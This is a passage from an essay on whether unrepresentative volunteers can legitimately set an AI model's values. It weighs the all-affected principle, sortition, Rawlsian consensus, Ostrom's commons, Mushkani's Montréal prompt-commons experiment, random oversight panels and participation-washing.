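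Sarah Song objects that the all-affected principle sets no boundary on who decides, since almost everyone in the world may have some claim to take part. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle excludes people, and that rights based on interests need not be equal. Mark Warren, in the chapter after Goodin's, narrows the principle to people's interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. Those interests surely include how a person dies, but not a model's taste in films. Warren also counts protest, legal standing and advocacy groups as ways of having a say.

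Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, names two main rivals to the principle. One would give a say to people who share a national, social or cultural affinity, and the other to people who are subject to the decision. A chatbot's answer binds nobody, so its users would have little claim under the second rival until a court or hospital adopted the model and people could no longer avoid it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would give a say both to people who are subject to a decision and to people it affects in other ways.

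Volunteers who decide for everyone fail Goodin's standard outright, because the missing people were entitled to a vote. Every AI company fails it too. The standard is more useful for showing who is missing than for choosing among the arrangements a project could afford.

### A random sample with time to deliberate

Landemore would have ordinary citizens chosen by lot make laws. An assembly of between 150 and about 1,000 people would work together for an extended period, take proposals from the public and send central issues to a referendum. She prefers this to letting participants select themselves. People who come to open consultations are probably more diverse than elected officials, she writes, but "not demographically like the whole at all". Gifted speakers can also capture an open meeting, and she believes the Athenians moved some of their assembly's powers to a body chosen by lot for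 that reason. Wikipedia's requests for comment are also unrepresentative and open to capture.

Random samples become skewed too, because people can refuse to take part. The political scientist Christopher Achen reports in the same symposium that 80 percent of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly declined, as did well over 90 percent in Canada and the Netherlands. In several assemblies, well-educated people's share of the seats was more than double their share of the population. Landemore answers that quotas, payments to participants and paid childcare correct much of this skew, and that elected parliaments are far less representative.

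The comparison with parliaments seems fair, but quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure. Suppose a country splits 60/30/10 on assisted dying, as in the earlier example, where the 30 percent think it is always wrong. If 5 percent of these opponents accept an invitation and 12 percent of everyone else does, opponents will get about 15 percent of the seats instead of 30 (0.30 × 5 / (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 12) ≈ 0.15). The assembly could still have the right numbers of women, graduates and pensioners. A quota for opinions on assisted dying would fix this, but the organisers would need another for every contested subject.

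Landemore also cites studies in which deliberation left people better informed and persuaded them without polarising them. She also relies on a theorem about how diverse perspectives improve group decisions. The philosopher Joshua Cohen points out that the theorem assumes everyone shares the same goal. People who disagree about assisted dying do not share one. A random assembly's claim to decide moral questions therefore rests more on giving everyone an equal chance of being selected than on its ability to find the right answer.

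### Terms that opponents could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel is concerned more with whether the result is fair to people who disagree than with who decides. Following John Rawls, he starts from the fact that reasonable people in a free society keep disagreeing about morality. He therefore argues that developers should look for principles that people with different views could each endorse, instead of trying to find and impose the true moral view.

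Volunteers could look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that each side accepts for its own reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, might both want a model to describe their positions accurately. Volunteers could also use Rawls's veil of ignorance and choose principles as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be a dying man, his daughter or his doctor has a reason to protect all three.

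Even a skewed group, such as twelve young programmers, can pass this test if people unlike them would accept the terms they write. But the programmers have to guess what those people would accept, and the rule about parole officers that came from CIP's former prisoners shows how easily outsiders can miss something. The programmers would have to check their guesses with the people concerned, so they would still need participation. Fair terms may also settle too little, since both sides could accept an accurate description of the debate and still disagree about whether the model should help someone book a journey to a clinic.

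### Many communities with their own models

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, doubt that any set of values can suit everyone, because culture and context shape people's values. They want particular communities to shape models for particular uses, and contrast an app that advises voters with a video game character. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call for "many legitimate centers of oversight" in *Positive Alignment*. Users and communities would choose the goals a model helps them pursue, so its guidance would rest on their consent.

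Unrepresentative volunteers do the least damage when each community sets values only for its own model, since a hospice's model doesn't have to represent the whole country. A few active members may still speak for the rest of their community. Separating communities also removes opponents from the discussion, as the split between the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias did. People who belong to no organised community would still get a default chosen by someone else.

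### Whether skew defeats authority or narrows it

David Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that most writers concentrate on who is entitled to decide, a group he calls the constituency. He thinks the constituency has to be settled together with the decision's domain (the people and places it applies to) and its scope (the issues on the agenda). An unrepresentative group of volunteers could therefore keep some authority by accepting a smaller domain or a narrower scope.

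OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers could reasonably set a model's values for themselves and for users who chose it knowing who had made it. They could probably also judge for a wider public whether an answer about assisted dying described each position accurately, because their age and sex matter less to that task. But they had no comparable right to decide which position a model used in every school should favour.

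Skew thus usually narrows a project's claim to authority, but defeats it when the skew results from deliberate exclusion. For example, the leaders of Croatian Wikipedia lost the right to decide even for their own contributors when they blocked their critics. A project that hides its skew has a related problem, because users can't knowingly choose its values.

### Where Ostrom's theory stops fitting

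Ostrom studied people who mostly made rules for themselves. The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*, a post from the research group that studied Croatian Wikipedia, lists other features that her cases shared. Their populations were stable, and farmers expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, so a good reputation was worth protecting. Members had similar interests, without large differences in wealth, ethnicity or other traits that might divide them. Ostrom also deliberately chose communities that had lasted. Online contributors are scattered and often anonymous, and most have no stake in the project to pass on to their children.

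Ostrom's farmers were similar to one another, and this is the hardest feature of her cases to do without. A community needs pluralistic values because its members disagree deeply, and her cases offer little evidence about such groups. The scale is also very different. If 13,500 volunteers set the values of a model with ten million users, only about one user in 740 has a say. Garrido-Merchán calls a commons unstable if it lets members take without contributing, but a public model exists so that people can use it without contributing.

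Ostrom's theory fits the model's default replies better than it fits the dataset, because a default is scarce in much the way that water is. Text isn't scarce, so a dataset can hold a thousand stories for each side of a dispute. But when people ask a question without saying whose view they want, the model gives each of them one reply, and that default rules out the alternatives.

Irrigators share scarce water by taking turns or digging separate channels. A model could similarly alternate between views, as in distributional pluralism, or have different defaults in different places. It could also include several views in one reply. Combining views doesn't help with a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to give a terminally ill man a clinic's address, so communities that disagreed about it would need separate defaults.

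Defenders of the commons can combine separate defaults with Ostrom's principle of nested organisation. For example, hospices in two countries could set different rules on discussing assisted dying, while a joint body that included users would prohibit all models from pressuring anyone to die. Goodin's tiers of government have the same structure.

Somebody would still have to decide which questions are local and which default each person gets. If the default depends on location, a dissenter gets the neighbours' values. If users choose, many will probably keep the first setting they see. The joint body would also need the knowledge and the power to intervene in time, which Wikipedia's upper layer lacked for years in the Croatian case.

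### Paying and recruiting the missing people

A project can try to reduce the skew itself. Recruitment is the least controversial method, but even Aya's worldwide effort attracted more than twice as many men as women. Achen says bringing reluctant people into citizens' assemblies would cost a great deal of public money.

Payment can also distort what people contribute. Peter and Devlin cite research showing that paid data workers tend to put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views. A project could therefore pay a perfectly balanced group of raters and still collect answers that reflect its organizers' opinions. It would do better to pay people for their time regardless of their answers, and not to reject work just because it differs from the majority's.

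### Quotas and a minority veto in Montréal

In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025) tried out stronger rules with community organisations in Montréal. He recruited participants through disability advocates, immigrant support groups and others. They wrote 443 prompts (instructions that steer a finished model) about streets and public spaces. Mushkani expanded the collection to 3,317 by paraphrasing the prompts and adding scenarios.

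He compared three sets of rules. Under the open rules, any registered contributor could add a prompt. Under the curated rules, maintainers applied quotas for groups of authors and for topics, and every prompt needed a counterpart that promoted an opposing value. The third set added a minority veto, which let organisations representing particular groups flag an output as harmful. Flagging suspended the prompt until a review, with a right of appeal.

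A language model then had to choose between a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a compromise option in disputes about transport and public space. It chose the compromise 24 percent of the time with a single author's strongly opinionated prompt, and 48 to 52 percent of the time with prompts from the commons. The result under the open rules was also in that range, so the quotas and the veto account for little of the increase. Mushkani chose the single-author prompt because it was opinionated, so almost any mixture of prompts would look moderate by comparison.

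The satisfaction ratings are more encouraging. Across six groups, including seniors, disabled people and religious minorities, average satisfaction was 4.35 out of 7 with the single author's prompt, 4.92 with quotas and 5.48 with the veto. Quotas also reduced the differences between the groups. But Mushkani doesn't report how many people gave these ratings, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

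Mushkani's most striking result is the time he reports for fixing harmful outputs, which averaged 30.5 hours under the open rules and 5.6 hours with the veto. He drew these times at random from distributions with assumed averages of 36 and 6 hours rather than measuring them, so the result is not evidence that the veto speeds up fixes.

Expanding a dataset can hide a gap in it without filling it. None of the 443 original prompts contained the word "Indigenous", but about 46 prompts in the expanded set (1.4 percent) do. The expansion added the word, so a planner cannot learn from its appearance there what Indigenous residents want. Mushkani treats the low figures for such terms as a reason to recruit more widely.

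Contributors lose some privacy under quotas. Mushkani's rules require them to declare their affiliation, which in a project on assisted dying could mean disclosing a religion or an illness. Somebody must also choose which groups get a quota and which organisations represent them.

Vetoes can block too many acceptable answers. If 12 organisations each object to 5 percent of acceptable answers, and their objections are independent, only 54 percent of those answers remain (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). On assisted dying, a church might block any answer that calls it acceptable, while a patients' group might block any answer that calls it wrong. A neutral description could satisfy both, but the model might also refuse to discuss the subject. A veto over particular harms, with a deadline for review, would be safer than a veto over any answer a group dislikes.

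Mushkani also proposes "prompt strikes", in which contributors temporarily withdraw their prompts to protest against misuse. This gives them some power against a city government that ignores them. Strikes work because the model reads the prompts whenever it answers. Raters who walked out after a training run would have no such effect, since the model would keep what it had learned from them.

### A random panel over the volunteers

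Volunteers could keep drafting rules and labelling cases while a random panel of the public decided whether to accept the results. The volunteers would then not need to be typical of the people affected. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, who compares citizens' assemblies with juries, suggests that citizens may handle a structured question better than open-ended policy. A panel could therefore examine 20 disputed rules, each with examples of the answers it produces, instead of writing a constitution from scratch.

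Leib would also have members swear an oath to act for the public. In the French citizens' convention on climate change, 22 of the 150 members said they spoke for the public, and about a third said they spoke only for themselves.

The panel would have to be much larger than a jury. A random panel of 12 has a 28 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). For a panel of 100, the chance is almost zero. If nine in ten people decline, filling 100 seats takes about 1,000 invitations. The project must also pay for the members' time, childcare and neutral facilitators.

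A panel that can throw out a year of the volunteers' work may drive them away, but one that can only advise them may achieve nothing. The panel could instead send back a rule it objects to, explain why, let the volunteers revise it, and take a final vote on the revision. Despite the expense, this looks like the best remedy for a model whose defaults reach the general public, because it gives people who would never volunteer a chance to stop a bad rule. It would be a waste of money for a model that only its contributors use.

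### Participation as cover

None of these remedies matters if someone outside the process makes the real decision. Peter and Devlin discuss other researchers' charge that some organisations engage in "participation-washing", using cheap or free labour to look inclusive while denying people meaningful influence. They place the PRISM dataset and Anthropic's experiment with the American public at the consultative end of the scale of participation, because participants had no power over the finished models. They report that Anthropic later adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

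Achen makes a similar accusation about Ireland, where citizens' assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and liberalising abortion. He thinks politicians already knew that most voters agreed, and wanted the assemblies to take the blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that if the politicians couldn't act without the assemblies, the assemblies mattered. She also cites an OECD review of more than 600 cases. Only 55 had data, and in 81 percent of those, public authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations.

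Achen and Landemore could both be right about Ireland, since an assembly can give politicians political cover and still change the law. A better test of cover is whether the sponsor would have had to accept a result it disliked. Irish voters made the final decisions in referendums, while the Americans who wrote a constitution for Anthropic had no power to make the final decision. A sponsor could at least announce in advance which results it will accept, and give reasons whenever it rejects one.

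Participation can also make some criticism harder to express. Cohen recalls that people often asked opponents of the Vietnam War how they would end it, though the opponents didn't need a plan to know something was wrong. Someone who thinks no machine should advise the dying has nothing to add to a list of principles for doing it well. A project shouldn't treat that person's absence as consent, or require critics to join before considering their objections.

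### What writers want from a model of their own

Writers supply much of the text that language models learn from, and some have considered how they would govern a model. For *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap*, Guo, Schnitzler and Gero (2026) held four online workshops in which over 100 creative writers imagined a language model by and for writers. The participants proposed 259 metaphors for it, including a community garden, a monastic order and the graffiti wall in a bar's bathroom, and worked out who would contribute to each and who would look after it.

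The writers insisted on consent, and many wanted contributors to renew it periodically. One participant suggested a "kill switch" for a model whose community had stopped taking part. OpenAssistant's data, by contrast, is still available to developers long after the project closed. Most of the writers cared more about recognition than payment, and some hoped to see their own influence in the model's writing.

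Many disliked formal limits on membership. One group preferred the example of a church, where anyone may enter but those who stay mostly share its values. Such soft boundaries would, by design, skew participation towards people who share the group's values, and Ostrom's principles favour clearer boundaries. But soft boundaries suit the small model the writers had in mind, which would openly reflect the values of a close group. Such a group doesn't need to represent outsiders because it claims no authority over them.

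The writers were already interested in more ethical models, and the organisers asked them to think about community governance, so their support for it is unsurprising. Writers who reject AI altogether might have objected to the exercise. The small models they preferred have a practical advantage, because a group could afford to retrain one whenever a member withdrew a story. A writer who withdrew a story from a large public model might wait months for the next training run.
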